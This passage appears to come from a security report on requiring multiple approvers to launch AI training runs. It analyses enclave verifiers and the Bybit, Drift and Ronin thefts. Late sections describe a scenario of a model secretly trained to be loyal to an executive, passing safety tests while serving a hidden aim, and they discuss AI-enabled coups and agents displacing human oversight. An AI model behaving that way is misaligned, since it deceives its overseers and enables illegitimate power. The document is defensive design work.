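Removing a compromised approver, like any change to either group, requires new shares. However, enclaves that started under the old manifest still trust the old manifest set. The documentation of *qos_core 0.7.0* warns that a compromised manifest set could obtain the key from one of these enclaves, so the company has to shut them down quickly.

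The host administrator can stop the enclave or withhold a message. If the verifier treats missing information as a refusal, these actions can only prevent or delay a launch. An outsider could copy the approved software and run it in a different AWS account, but the host role hash would reveal this, and neither a careful share holder nor a running enclave would release the key to the copy.

Amazon is in a much stronger position because it operates the Nitro machines, designs the Nitro hardware and controls the root certificate. If it signed an attestation for software that wasn't running, the holder of a key share would still see a valid document. Turnkey accepts this and says it trusts the attestations because it trusts Amazon. A company worried about its own employees might reasonably trust Amazon too, but a rival government probably wouldn't.

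With other enclaves, such as AMD's, the chip maker vouches for the hardware while a different company may operate the machine. A designer could run verifiers on two unrelated kinds of enclave and require both to approve a launch, so that no single provider could forge permission. QuorumOS would need more work to do this, since Turnkey lists support for Google's and Microsoft's clouds as research.

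### A launch verifier in an enclave

The launch verifier could run inside a Nitro enclave, but a training job could not, because the enclave has no direct access to accelerators or a network. The manifest set would approve the verifier's code, and the share set would release a launch key to it. The five approvers would then sign individual job manifests as before. After counting three valid signatures, the verifier would use the launch key to sign a permit for that job, and the cluster would start only jobs with a permit.

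The manifest set and share set would each need to be at least as hard to defeat as the launch quorum. In Turnkey's example, both have a two-of-three rule. With the same invented 5% annual chance of theft for each key as before, and independent thefts, the chance of losing at least two of three is

`3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.00725`

or about 1 in 138. A thief with two share holders' keys and copies of their encrypted shares could reconstruct the launch key and issue permits for any job. That is about six times as likely as the theft of three of the five approvers' keys, at 1 in 860. If key forwarding also let the manifest set obtain the launch key, and the thief could start enclaves in the company's account, the chance of losing at least one of the two groups would be about 1 in 69. Both groups should therefore have at least a three-of-five rule.

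The designer should also allow key forwarding only between enclaves with the same manifest. A replacement machine could then get the launch key without anyone's help, but a new version of the verifier would need the share holders' help. Turnkey has to keep a busy service running, but a launch verifier might approve only a few jobs a week, so if every copy failed at once, new jobs could wait until the share holders were available.

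Turnkey's defaults would be unsafe for this purpose. Its quickstart uses a manifest set with one member and a publicly known development key, and its command-line tool selects a development share set if the customer doesn't specify one. Turnkey tells customers to replace these before handling anything sensitive.

The verifier also has to keep its list of used job numbers, but an enclave loses everything when it restarts. If the host stored the list, its administrator could restart the enclave and supply yesterday's copy, which wouldn't include today's job. Encrypting the list would hide its contents but wouldn't show that it was the latest version. The enclave could instead send a fresh random number to a separate log service, which would sign that number together with the current list's hash. The administrator couldn't prepare this signature in advance, but the verifier would have to trust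 the log service and refuse jobs whenever the service was down.

The hardest requirement is that the accelerators must not work without the launch key. If only the scheduler checks the permit, an administrator can bypass it by starting a job by hand. The company could instead encrypt the training data and have the verifier release the decryption key after approval. This would protect that dataset if no unencrypted copies existed, but the administrator could still train a model on other data.

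A more complete solution would be accelerators that reject jobs without a permit, as in the chip-level licensing proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that NVIDIA's H100 already has counters for operations and data transfers, which a manufacturer could adapt to enforce limits set by a licence. But the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware, so the survey ranks this as the weakest of three designs against a determined adversary. With today's accelerators, an enclave can protect the count of signatures but can't stop an administrator from using the chips without permission.

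### Audits and known weaknesses

Turnkey says that QuorumOS has passed "multiple rigorous audits, internal and external", and its website also mentions independent audits, but Turnkey doesn't name an auditor in either statement. Its *Trust Center* lists a SOC 2 Type II assessment, which examines whether a company follows its stated security controls and isn't a detailed review of the code.

At least one outside security firm, Trail of Bits, has examined the design. Its promotional case study, *Beyond bug hunting* (2025), reports that the firm advised Turnkey on its enclaves, including how they verify each other, a step key forwarding depends on. The case study does not list any flaws. Trail of Bits publishes audits only with the client's permission, so an unpublished full report may exist. Anyone planning to rely on QuorumOS for training approvals should ask to see any such report or pay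 for a new audit.

*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* gives some idea of what such a report might contain. It describes a Trail of Bits audit of another enclave system, which processes private messages with AI. The auditors found 28 problems, eight of them serious. Some settings and hardware information could affect the enclave without appearing in its attestation, and the system could accept an old attestation as current. A launch verifier with the first weakness could show share holders the correct hashes while an unmeasured setting changed its behaviour.

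The AI service Venice, whose audit Mostov discusses, is an even closer parallel to a training cluster. The first enclave's encryption and attestation were sound, but the service didn't verify the software on the server with the accelerators, and requests could continue after that server failed its checks. A training cluster could fail in the same way if it protected the verifier but sent the verifier's permit to machines running unknown software.

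Cantina's *Coinbase*, an audit of the cryptocurrency company's enclave system, found that removing a software version from the approved list did not cancel the signing keys already registered under it. Coinbase fixed the problem. If a company discovered a flaw in its launch verifier, it would also need to replace the launch key, because an enclave running the faulty version would still have the old one.

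An audit may also miss parts of a system. zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack*, which examined another platform for running software in enclaves, found that code running before the main program could leak secrets. The auditors acknowledged overlooking some of the ways the system handled keys and recommended a further audit of its key service.

In 2025, several academic teams defeated protections in Intel and AMD enclaves by placing a device between the processor and its memory. These attacks need physical access, so an employee working remotely could not carry them out. Amazon's control of its data centres gives Turnkey some protection, but an AI developer that ran the enclave in its own building would have the access needed to attack its own verifier. Outside approvers who want the enclave to restrain the developer should have an independent company host it.

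Turnkey claims that its system remains safe "as long as enclaves are not compromised". A training cluster could rely less on its enclaves if the scheduler checked the approvers' original signatures as well as the permit. A thief who extracted the launch key from an enclave would still need three approvals, unless they could also replace the scheduler.

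## The Bybit theft: when approvers sign away the check

QuorumOS prevents an administrator from replacing a program unless a quorum signs the replacement. It can't help if the quorum's members think they are signing something else. Signers at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, made this mistake on 21 February 2025, and thieves took about $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea.

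The money was in a "cold wallet", where Bybit kept reserves that it didn't need for daily trading. The wallet was a program on the Ethereum blockchain that released funds only after at least three designated people had signed a request. The program was a verifier, and the signers were its approvers. The wallet software came from a supplier called Safe, and the approvers read each request on Safe's website before signing it.

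### An altered website

According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, the attackers began by tricking one of Safe's developers, taking over his workstation and stealing the temporary credentials for Safe's account at Amazon's cloud service. The credentials got them past the second login factor, and they worked during his usual hours to avoid attention. But in the week after the theft, Sygnia, one of two security firms that Bybit hired, didn't know when the attackers had reached the developer's machine or how they had gained access to Safe's systems, DL News reports.

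The other firm, Verichains, found that someone had probably replaced a file on Safe's website on 19 February (Richardson, 2025, *Bybit Forensic Investigation Determines $1,480,000,000 Hack Stemmed From Vulnerability in Safe Wallet*). The altered website was therefore online for about two days before the theft.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) examined the file for the security firm NCC Group in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The website worked normally for Safe's other customers. When a Bybit approver was about to sign a transfer from the cold wallet, the file sent a different request to the approver's signing software. It then put the original details back next to the new signature. The next approver saw an ordinary transfer waiting for approval, and the file made the same substitution.

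This left a clue on Safe's servers, because the first signature didn't match the transfer stored with it. A service that checked each signature on arrival would have rejected it, and Safe appears to have added such a check after the theft. But Rivas and colleagues point out that the attackers could also have changed the page to display an ordinary transfer while storing the malicious request with its matching signature.

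### What the approvers signed

A wallet of this kind consists of two programs. The first holds the money and the address of the second, which contains the rules for releasing the money. Anyone who changes that address replaces the wallet's rules.

The request that Bybit's approvers signed made the wallet run the attackers' code with the wallet's own powers. The wallet's program confirmed that enough of the right people had signed that exact request, then ran the code. The code replaced the address of the wallet's program with the address of one the attackers controlled, which let them empty the wallet without any more signatures from Bybit's approvers.

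The control failed because a quorum of approvers had signed a change that removed the quorum requirement. The cryptography worked throughout. Nobody forged a signature, and the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025) stated that outside researchers found no vulnerability in Safe's wallet programs.

Bybit emphasised that neither firm had found any sign of a break-in at Bybit itself. This is consistent with the other accounts, but it doesn't clear Bybit of responsibility, because Bybit chose to rely on Safe's website. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026), a study of security failures at cryptocurrency companies, faults Bybit for weak oversight of outside signing software and for too little independent checking before approval.

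### Three defects

All the approvers read about the request on the same website, so one altered file was enough to deceive them all, even if their keys were independent.

Their signing devices probably couldn't show them what the request would do either. No public record shows exactly what appeared on the devices, so Rivas and colleagues reconstructed some likely screens. On a typical one, the genuine and malicious requests both appear as long strings of characters, and the clearest warning is that a field for the type of operation contains 1 instead of 0. Some devices can't display even that, so the owner has to sign without seeing the details. The attackers also made their code look like an ordinary transfer of tokens. An approver who noticed the 1 might still have signed, because Bybit had approved a legitimate operation of the same type on 14 January.

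The wallet's rules were also defective because they let the same three signatures authorise a routine transfer or replace the program that counted signatures. Bybit mostly needed to send money to its everyday wallet, and Rivas and colleagues suggest that a simpler program, limited to transfers, could have been enough.

Fixing only the rules would not have made Bybit safe. The attackers controlled the website, so they could have substituted a transfer to their own account, and the approvers might have signed it. But a transfer has an amount and a destination, which a signing device can display clearly. The wallet could also have limited the amount or accepted only destinations that Bybit had registered in advance.

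### Testing the remedies

Each approver could have exposed the substitution by computing the request's hash on a second computer and comparing it with the one on the signing device. The two hashes would have differed even if the approver had copied the details from Safe's altered website, because those details described the original transfer.

The check costs each approver a second machine and a few minutes per request, and it requires care. A SHA-256 hash has 64 characters in its usual written form, and a busy person might compare only the first four and the last four. An attacker could match those eight characters after about

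`16⁸ ≈ 4.3 billion`

attempts, which is feasible on an ordinary computer if the request contains something harmless to vary, such as a comment. It is better to let the second machine scan the hash from the device's screen and compare all of it. This detects a substituted request, but it can't detect a harmful request that the requester wrote that way, because both machines will produce the same hash.

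A readable summary on the signing device would have helped if it had read, "This replaces the program that controls the wallet." But stating a request's effect that plainly is difficult. The format Bybit's wallet used can label the main fields of a request, but Rivas and colleagues note that it can't describe an operation nested inside one of them. A device that relied on the name of the attackers' function might have displayed a transfer of zero tokens. Supporting more operations also requires more software on the device, which could have flaws of its own.

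Simulation does not rely on names. A separate computer runs the request on a copy of the wallet and lists what changed. At Bybit, it would have shown that no money moved and that the wallet had a new controlling program, neither of which fits a transfer. The company has to maintain the simulator and keep it independent of the signing website. An attacker may also write code that behaves differently in a simulation, so a clean result is weaker evidence than a bad one.

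*Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes a related approach in which independent signers each work out what the exact bytes would do before signing them. The design handles requests like the one at Bybit through a separate approval process.

### Separate rules for changing the verifier

Raising the threshold alone would probably have done little for Bybit, since a fourth or fifth approver reading the same website would have seen the same false transfer. A waiting period would have been more useful. If any change to the wallet's program had taken effect only after 72 hours, and the wallet had announced pending changes through a channel outside Safe's control, Bybit would have had three days to investigate why a routine transfer had produced such an announcement.

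For this to work, the verifier has to recognise the change from its effect. Bybit's approvers thought they were making a transfer, so a rule that covered only requests labelled "program change" would not have applied. The requests being delayed must also be unable to overwrite the code that enforces the delay. Otherwise, an attacker who gets such a request signed can remove the waiting period along with the other checks.

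A training cluster could use the following rules:

1. A signed job manifest can only start a job. The job runs without permission to alter the verifier, its settings or the software on which it depends.
2. A new version of the verifier needs four of the five approvers, and at least two of them must build it from source and compare the results.
3. The new version takes effect 72 hours after the last signature. All five approvers receive a notice that doesn't pass through the signing website, and any one of them can suspend the change.
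4. Any approver can stop all new launches immediately.

The last rule deals with the main drawback of waiting, which is that it also delays urgent repairs. If an engineer finds a serious flaw, an approver can stop new launches while the repair goes through the normal process. The company loses up to a few days of new launches, but jobs already running can continue. Under a four-of-five rule, any two approvers can still block the repair, and so can anyone with the right to suspend it. The company therefore still needs a board or some other body to settle a deadlock.

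Delaying every transfer would have been disruptive for Bybit, because it sometimes needs to move money into its everyday wallet quickly. Changes to the wallet's program were presumably rare, so delaying those would have caused very little disruption. This is the practical argument for approving transfers and program changes separately.

### Approvals collected in advance

Thieves took about $285 million from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, on 1 April 2026. Any two of the five members of Drift's Security Council could approve an administrative change. According to *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, people posing as a trading firm began meeting Drift's staff in autumn 2025. They attended conferences and working sessions, helped fix minor problems, and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. Eventually the attackers got two council members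 to unknowingly sign transactions that handed over administrative control.

A Solana transaction normally expires about 90 seconds after its creation. The attackers used a feature called a durable nonce, which keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely, so they could collect approvals and wait. Protos' *Inside the $280M Drift hack* gives Drift's timeline:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | Someone sets up four durable nonce accounts, two linked to council members and two to the attackers |
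| 27 March | Drift changes the council's membership, as planned |
| 30 March | Another account appears, linked to a member of the new council |
| 1 April | The attackers use the approvals and take control within minutes |

The security firm BlockSec (2026) attributes the signatures to phishing or misleading requests, but the public accounts don't establish what the two members saw. *Drift Attributes $280mn Exploit to North Korean Hackers, Outlines Security Overhaul* reports that the security firm Mandiant later investigated, blamed a North Korean group, and found no stolen recovery phrases, which can be used to restore a wallet's keys. As at Bybit, the people with the keys approved a transfer of control, and the attackers then took the money.

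The attackers seem to have lost at least one approval when the membership changed, since they obtained another three days later. The policy-version and seven-day expiry rules in the EP-QUORUM example would have made their task harder, because approvals collected on 23 March would have been invalid by 1 April. The attackers could have tried to obtain both signatures in the same week, but would have had to deceive two people at about the same time.

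A launch verifier needs a minimum age for approvals as well as a maximum, because an expiry date doesn't slow down an attacker who already has enough fresh approvals. Blockaid, which sells transaction checks, says the two transactions that took over Drift were seconds apart. Drift had no delay between approval and execution. Crowell & Moring recommend a delay of 24 to 72 hours for major actions, and the hold suggested for Sigstore approvals is 24 hours.

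Crowell & Moring also recommend requiring a majority of signers, such as three of five. Drift's attackers would then have had to deceive one more person. That may be a real obstacle when attackers must deceive each signer separately, but it is a much smaller one when all the signers read the same altered page.

### What should a training approver see?

An approver of a training run faces a harder version of the problem at Bybit. Her signing device shows a short hash that stands for thousands of lines of configuration, plus code and data that nobody could read in full. According to *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, European payment rules require an approval code to be specific to the amount and the payee, and to become invalid if either changes. A phone can display both the amount and the payee, but no two facts describe a training run as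 well as those describe a payment.

Most runs resemble an earlier one, though, so the approver's screen could show how the new job differs from the last one approved. An invented example might look like this:

| | Last approved job | Proposed job |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators and time | 8,000 for 42 days | 8,000 for 42 days |
| Starting model | Model A | Model A |
| Training data | 412 files | 415 files: 3 added, none removed |
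| Tools available to the model | Code execution | Code execution, **internet access** |
| Changes to machine software | None | **Installs a new launch program** |
| Other settings | 3,900 lines | 61 lines changed, 58 of them folder names |

An approver who read the 61 changed lines in file order might reach the internet setting only after forty folder names. The comparison groups the changes by consequence, so she will notice the setting. The launch program is equivalent to Bybit's malicious request. The verifier should refuse any such job automatically, but the screen should still show it, because someone has tried to replace the control.

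If a setting is missing from both manifests but a code update has changed its default from "off" to "on", the two configuration files look identical while the jobs behave differently. The comparison tool therefore has to check the values the program will actually use. It should also flag any field it doesn't recognise instead of leaving it out.

A screen that compares each job only with the previous one can hide gradual growth. If every job is 10% larger than the one before, each increase looks modest, but the eighth job after the original is more than twice the original's size (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). The screen should therefore also compare each job with a fixed reference, such as the last job that received a full review.

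The verifier should supply the record of the earlier job, since a requester could otherwise choose a misleading one. Each approver's own machine should produce the comparison from the exact file she is about to sign. Ideally, the approvers would use at least two programs written by different teams, and no single program would be used by enough approvers to meet the quorum. An altered program could then deceive some of them but not a full quorum. Building and maintaining several programs takes more work, and their results will sometimes differ for reasons other than tampering.

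Simulation is less useful for training runs than at Bybit because a training run takes weeks, while a wallet transaction finishes almost at once. A ten-minute trial on a few isolated machines could show which files the job opens and whether it tries to reach the internet or change the launch software, but it would show almost nothing about what the finished model could do.

### Habitual approval

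Even a good comparison fails if people stop reading it. Rivas and colleagues conclude that Bybit's approvers signed without checking the contents carefully, and they advise designers to assume that this blind signing will happen. Their conclusion is a security firm's judgement after one theft, and it doesn't measure approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests pile up. Neither theft shows how often approvers would miss a bad training manifest.

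Approving training runs would certainly create the conditions for fatigue. If one request in 500 is malicious and an approver reviews five a week, she will see a malicious one about every two years, and she will learn from all the others that signing is safe.

Adding approvers may not compensate. Suppose that one approver working alone has a 30% chance of spotting a bad manifest. Three equally careful approvers, working independently, would have a

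`1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%`

chance that at least one spots it. But if each assumes that the others have read it, and so has only a 10% chance, the group's chance falls to

`1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%`

which is worse than the single careful approver. These figures are invented, but they show how the effect that Schrock warns about could cancel the benefit of a quorum.

A company can reduce the problem by asking approvers to sign less often, for example by exempting small jobs and restarts. Approvers who see two important requests a month are more likely to read them than those who see ten a day. The company could also assign each approver a different part to examine, such as the data, the code or the model's access to tools, and record who was responsible for what. Approvers would then find it harder to assume that a colleague had checked. But each part would have only one person checking it, so two people should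 still review the most dangerous changes.

The company could also occasionally send approvers a test manifest that contains a serious problem and has a job number the launch system will never accept. This would let the company measure how often its own approvers miss something. Approvers may resent the tests or learn to recognise them. Anyone who spots a bad manifest must report it in the same way even if it looks like a test, because otherwise a real attack could be dismissed as one.

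## The Ronin theft: when several keys are really one

The thieves who robbed the Ronin bridge in March 2022 needed five of nine signatures and got all five after breaking into one company. At Bybit and Drift, by contrast, the attackers had to get several people to sign something harmful. The Ronin thieves took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Fortune (2022) put the loss at around $622 million.

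Ronin is a blockchain that the Vietnamese company Sky Mavis set up for its online game, Axie Infinity, because transactions on Ethereum were slow and expensive. A bridge connected the two blockchains, so a player could deposit ether in a program on Ethereum and use an equivalent token on Ronin. To get the ether back, the player needed signatures from five of nine servers, called validators. The validators signed automatically, so no person reviewed each withdrawal.

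### Five signatures from one break-in

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. *Back to Building*, Ronin's report on the theft, explains that an attacker tricked a Sky Mavis employee with a targeted message, used the employee's access to get into the company's systems, and from there reached all four validators. The attacker still needed one more signature.

The fifth came from the Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game. In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, Sky Mavis had asked the DAO to help it provide free transactions, and the DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. In March, the attacker used a Sky Mavis server that handled free transactions to get a signature from the DAO's validator.

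It isn't clear whether the attacker ever had the DAO's private key. In Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis wrote both that the attacker had "hacked" five private keys and had obtained the DAO's signature through the server. If the second description is accurate, an HSM would have kept the DAO's key safe but still signed the attacker's withdrawals.

The thieves took the money on 23 March in two transactions. Sky Mavis found out six days later, when a user complained that he couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. The company admitted that it had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals.

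### Counting the separate targets

Ronin's nine validators would have been much safer if nine unconnected organisations had controlled them. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Linked By An Unstable Bridge* blames poor governance, pointing out that Ronin had only nine validators when Ethereum had 300,000, and Sky Mavis also called the small number of validators the root cause. But even a hundred validators would not have helped much if Sky Mavis had run most of them.

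A more useful measure is the smallest number of organisations an attacker must break into to get enough signatures. The table gives this number for Ronin, along with the smallest number that could block a withdrawal by refusing to sign. Both numbers assume that four unconnected organisations ran the other four validators.

| Rule | DAO's old permission | Organisations to break into | Organisations needed to block |
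|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | Still active | 1 | 2 |
| 5 of 9 | Withdrawn | 2 | 2 |
| 8 of 9 | Still active | 4 | 1 |
| 8 of 9 | Withdrawn | 5 | 1 |

So even without the forgotten permission, the five-of-nine rule would have required only two break-ins.

The designer of a training quorum can do the same count by listing, for each approver's key, every person, account and system that can produce a signature with it. The list should include temporary permissions, because an approver going on leave might let an assistant's account sign routine restarts and forget to revoke this permission when she returns. The verifier should reject any delegation without an end date. The company could also hire testers to see how many approvals they can obtain from inside its network.

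### How Sky Mavis changed the quorum

Sky Mavis immediately raised the requirement from five signatures to eight. It had chosen five because some validators fell behind the rest of the network or got stuck while catching up. Under the eight-of-nine rule, two stuck validators would stop every withdrawal. Sky Mavis's own four validators could also stop withdrawals, which they could not have done alone under the old rule.

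The company then added validators, reaching 11 by the time of its report, with a target of 21 within three months and more than 100 eventually. When the bridge reopened in June 2022, Ronin had also introduced different rules for different amounts:

| Withdrawal | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Under $1 million | 70% of validators |
| $1 million to $10 million | 90% of validators |
| $10 million or more | 90% of validators, human review and a seven-day review period |

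Both March transactions were large enough for the top tier. A thief with enough keys could avoid that tier by splitting the money into withdrawals of less than $1 million, so Ronin added a daily limit of $50 million on smaller withdrawals. Even with that limit, a thief who went unnoticed for six days could have taken $300 million, about half the amount originally stolen. An administrator could also reset the limit on a busy day, which creates much the same weakness as an emergency override.

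A training cluster could use similar tiers, with three signatures for an ordinary large run and five for the largest. The lower tier would need a monthly limit on total approved accelerator-hours, or a requester could split a very large run into several ordinary ones.

Ronin also created a separate group of "governors", who vote on new validators, thresholds and changes to the bridge's programs. This resembles the separation between keyholders and approvers suggested for a launch system. The separation helps only if an attacker who gets the validators' keys can't get the governors' keys the same way.

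### The probability of theft

If each of n keys has a chance p of being stolen in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least m of them is

`P = Σ C(n,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n−k),   for k from m to n`

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k keys from n. Each term is the chance that a thief gets exactly k keys.

With three of five keys and a 5% risk for each, the formula gives about 0.12%, the figure used in earlier examples. With five of nine keys and the same risk, it gives about 0.003%, or 1 in 30,000. That second figure means little if one break-in can produce all five signatures, as at Ronin. All the percentages in this section are illustrative, because nobody has measured such risks for training approvers.

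A less extreme case is more realistic. Suppose that five approvers keep their keys on separate devices, but there is a 1% chance each year that an attacker takes over a shared system that exposes all five. It could be the login service, as with Sigstore, or the software that the company uses to install updates on every approver's laptop. The chance that a thief gets at least three keys is then

`0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116 ≈ 0.0111`

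or about 1.1%, nearly ten times the risk without the shared system.

Requiring more signatures barely reduces this risk. A four-of-five rule lowers it only from 1.1% to 1.0%, because an attacker who takes over the shared system still gets every key. Halving the chance of that takeover would lower the risk to about 0.6% without making honest approvals any harder to collect.

### The probability of deadlock

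Each additional signature also makes it more likely that too few approvers are available. If each of five approvers is available 90% of the time, independently, a three-of-five rule fails when no more than two are available:

`0.1⁵ + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ + 10 × 0.9² × 0.1³ ≈ 0.0086`

So the company can't reach a quorum about 0.86% of the time. The table compares this with the other possible rules for five approvers.

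| Signatures required | Annual theft risk, independent keys | With the 1% shared risk | Share of time without a quorum | Refusals that block a launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 0.05% | 4 |
| 3 | 0.12% | 1.1% | 0.86% | 3 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 1.0% | 8.1% | 2 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 1.0% | 41% | 1 |

Requiring four signatures instead of three makes deadlock more than nine times as common, and it hardly improves security if a shared system exposes the keys. The theft figures cover a whole year, while the availability figures are for a single moment, so a designer can't just add them. A company that can wait two days for a missing approver will reach a quorum more often than the table shows.

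A shared cause can also make several approvers unavailable at once. If a public holiday or login service failure makes all five unavailable 2% of the time, the three-of-five rule fails about 2.8% of the time instead of 0.86%.

The last column comes from counting the approvers left after r refuse. These n − r approvers can't approve the job if n − r is less than m, so the smallest number of refusals that blocks a launch is n − m + 1. This number and m always add up to n + 1, so for a fixed group of approvers, making a launch harder to force through makes it easier to block. Adding approvers can make both harder, but only if the approvers are independent.

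### Approvers who answer to one person

If one executive can appoint, dismiss or give orders to at least three of the five approvers, the effective quorum is also one, no matter how well the approvers protect their keys.

Suppose an executive wants approval for a run that breaks the company's safety rules, and each of the five approvers has an independent 30% chance of giving in. The chance that at least three give in is about 16%. But if the executive can replace approvers who refuse, the executive will eventually get the three approvals needed, after asking ten people on average. The quorum would then delay the run and require some awkward dismissals, but it wouldn't prevent the run.

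Approvers who expect their manager to decide their bonus or promotion may approve a doubtful run without a direct order or threat. The records would still show five separate people and three valid signatures.

This could matter far beyond one company. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a country, and that leaders of AI companies are among those best placed to try. In the past, coup leaders needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI systems that surpass human experts might replace those people, so coup leaders would no longer risk their refusal.

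In one route the report describes, an executive could have a model trained to be secretly loyal to them. The model would pass its safety tests and serve its users normally until the executive needed it. It could also help train later models with the same loyalty, some of which might end up in government or the military. Forethought therefore wants security that can withstand even the most senior executives. An approver who examines the training data and code might catch the secret loyalty at the start.

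The report suggests requiring permission from several people for access to models without safety restrictions, but it doesn't propose a launch quorum. It also suggests having several people review all code used in a model's development, though Forethought acknowledges that two reviewers could conspire to write and approve the code for a secret loyalty. The report would also divide training among teams, so that different people write the rules for a model's behaviour, turn those rules into training data and run the training.

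A launch quorum that exempted small jobs could miss this threat. Forethought points out that any fine-tuning, a short round of further training, could create a model that breaks its original rules, and that technical staff fine-tune models often. A company would therefore need to require approval for any job, however small, that produces a model for sensitive work. It could allow unapproved experiments whose results had to stay in an isolated environment.

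### How likely is this threat?

Forethought's scenarios depend on AI far more capable than the systems available when it published the report. The description of *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with Forethought researcher Davidson, gives an estimated 10% likelihood of AI-enabled coups over 30 years. This figure has to be a judgement, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate.

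Other people worry more about hackers than executives, since many more people are outside an AI company than in charge of one. A hacker who impersonated a trusted employee could also alter a model's training. Independent approvers protect against both threats, so a company can use a quorum without settling this disagreement. The disagreement does affect how a company spends its money, because better tokens would do little about a domineering chief executive.

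Hadshar, another Forethought researcher, is more concerned about power becoming concentrated gradually. In an interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, she argued that a small elite could gain control over political and economic decisions without a deliberate coup. A launch quorum offers little protection against this, because each training run might be lawful and reasonable by itself, so honest approvers would sign every one.

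An executive may already need the cooperation of fewer people than before. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes AI companies as passing more and more of their research to AI agents, a process that would end with no human directing, reviewing or authorising that research. It cites an OpenAI figure of 5.7 agent workdays per human researcher per day. If agents write the code, prepare the data and run the tests, few employees may be able to notice a suspicious run, let alone refuse to work on it.

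Requiring named people to sign would preserve at least one point where humans could refuse. But the approvers may depend on the same agents to explain a manifest with thousands of lines. If an executive controlled those agents, a false summary could mislead all five approvers at once, much as Safe's altered website misled Bybit's signers. At least some approvers should therefore use a tool that the executive can't alter, such as a model from another developer.

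### Signatures from separately appointed groups

The most direct remedy is to require signatures from groups appointed by different bodies. For example, six approvers could be split into three pairs, with one pair appointed by management, one by the independent members of the board, and one by an outside body. A launch would need one signature from each pair.

An executive who controls management's pair still has to persuade someone in each of the other two pairs. Under a plain three-of-six rule, the executive would need only one more person. The group rule also makes it harder to steal enough keys. If each key has a 5% chance of being stolen, a thief has about a 0.09% chance of getting enough under the group rule, compared with about 0.22% under the plain rule.

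The group rule makes deadlock more likely. If each person is available 90% of the time, it fails about 3% of the time, compared with 0.13% for the plain rule. It also lets two people from the same pair block any launch, whereas blocking one under the plain rule takes four refusals.

The appointments have to be independent in practice. A founder with a majority of the company's votes may choose the board and so control two of the three pairs. The executive must also be unable to change the group rule or the approver list without the other groups' consent. As an extra precaution, the verifier could ignore a new approver's signatures for the first 30 days, which would slow down anyone trying to get a run approved by replacing the approvers who refused.

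### For and against outside approvers

An outside approver doesn't depend on the executive for a salary or promotion, and may be able to tell a regulator about an alarming request. The company also has to tell the outsider that a run is planned. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the organisers of a coup could act secretly and quickly because governments lack oversight of the AI that companies use internally. If every large run needed an outside signature, an executive would have to get around the verifier to train a model in secret.

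The first drawback is delay. If every launch requires the signature of one outsider who is available 90% of the time, a three-of-five quorum fails about 10% of the time. Including two outsiders among the five, and requiring only one of them to sign, reduces this to about 1.6%. An outsider may also need longer to understand a run than an employee who has followed the project for months.

The second risk is leaks, which become more likely with each additional signer. The company could let outside signers read the full manifest only in a secure room at its offices. They should still bring their own signing devices, because otherwise the company would control what they signed.

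Capture is harder to prevent. An auditor who depends on the company for fees may be reluctant to refuse, and an official may hope for a job there later. A regulator could reduce the auditor's dependence by choosing the auditor and collecting the fee from the company. Having governments as signers is also a problem, because Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to attempt a coup. A president who feared a coup might insist that loyal officials become approvers, which would strengthen the president's own position. Forethought recommends giving oversight to several public bodies, including legislatures and courts.

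Requiring some outside signers therefore seems worth the delay for the largest runs, provided they come from at least two institutions and can't approve a run without the company's own staff. The case is weaker for routine jobs, because the outside signers would have to read far more requests and might stop reading them carefully.

### Rotation, protected refusal and published logs

Rotation makes it harder to prepare a loyal quorum in advance. Suppose the company has 15 trained approvers and randomly selects five for each job, any three of whom can approve it. If an executive has three loyal approvers in the pool, the chance that all three are selected is

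`C(12,2) / C(15,5) = 66 / 3003 ≈ 2.2%`

If the same five people always approved jobs and those three were among them, the executive would succeed every time. But with rotation, an executive who can resubmit the job with trivial changes gets a new draw each time, and the chance of success reaches about 49% after 30 attempts. The same five approvers should therefore judge every revised version of a job. Rotation also does not help if the executive can pressure all 15.

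Protected refusal deals with that pressure more directly. Approvers could serve fixed terms, and dismissing or demoting them could require the board's agreement. Forethought recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation for whistleblowers. An approver would need both if she refused a run and the executive then tried to start it another way. Such protection often works slowly, however, so an approver may still sign to keep her job even if she expects to win a lawsuit three years later.

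The company could also make retaliation harder by giving the signers' names to the board and an outside auditor but not to management.

Published logs could expose pressure on approvers that no single signature would show. They should include refusals, dismissals and changes to the approver list, because a record of approvals alone would look the same whether the executive had replaced nobody or seven people. Forethought recommends sharing information of this kind with several trusted parties when publishing it would be dangerous, and notes that companies may worry about their logs being used against them in court. A log may also discourage an executive from dismissing several approvers in a short time, because the executive would have to explain the dismissals.

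Someone also has to read the public log of training approvals. The Ronin thieves' transactions appeared on Ethereum's public ledger immediately, but Sky Mavis noticed the theft only six days later, after a customer complained. A company that publishes such a log should pay someone outside management to check every new entry, and give that person the power to suspend a launch.
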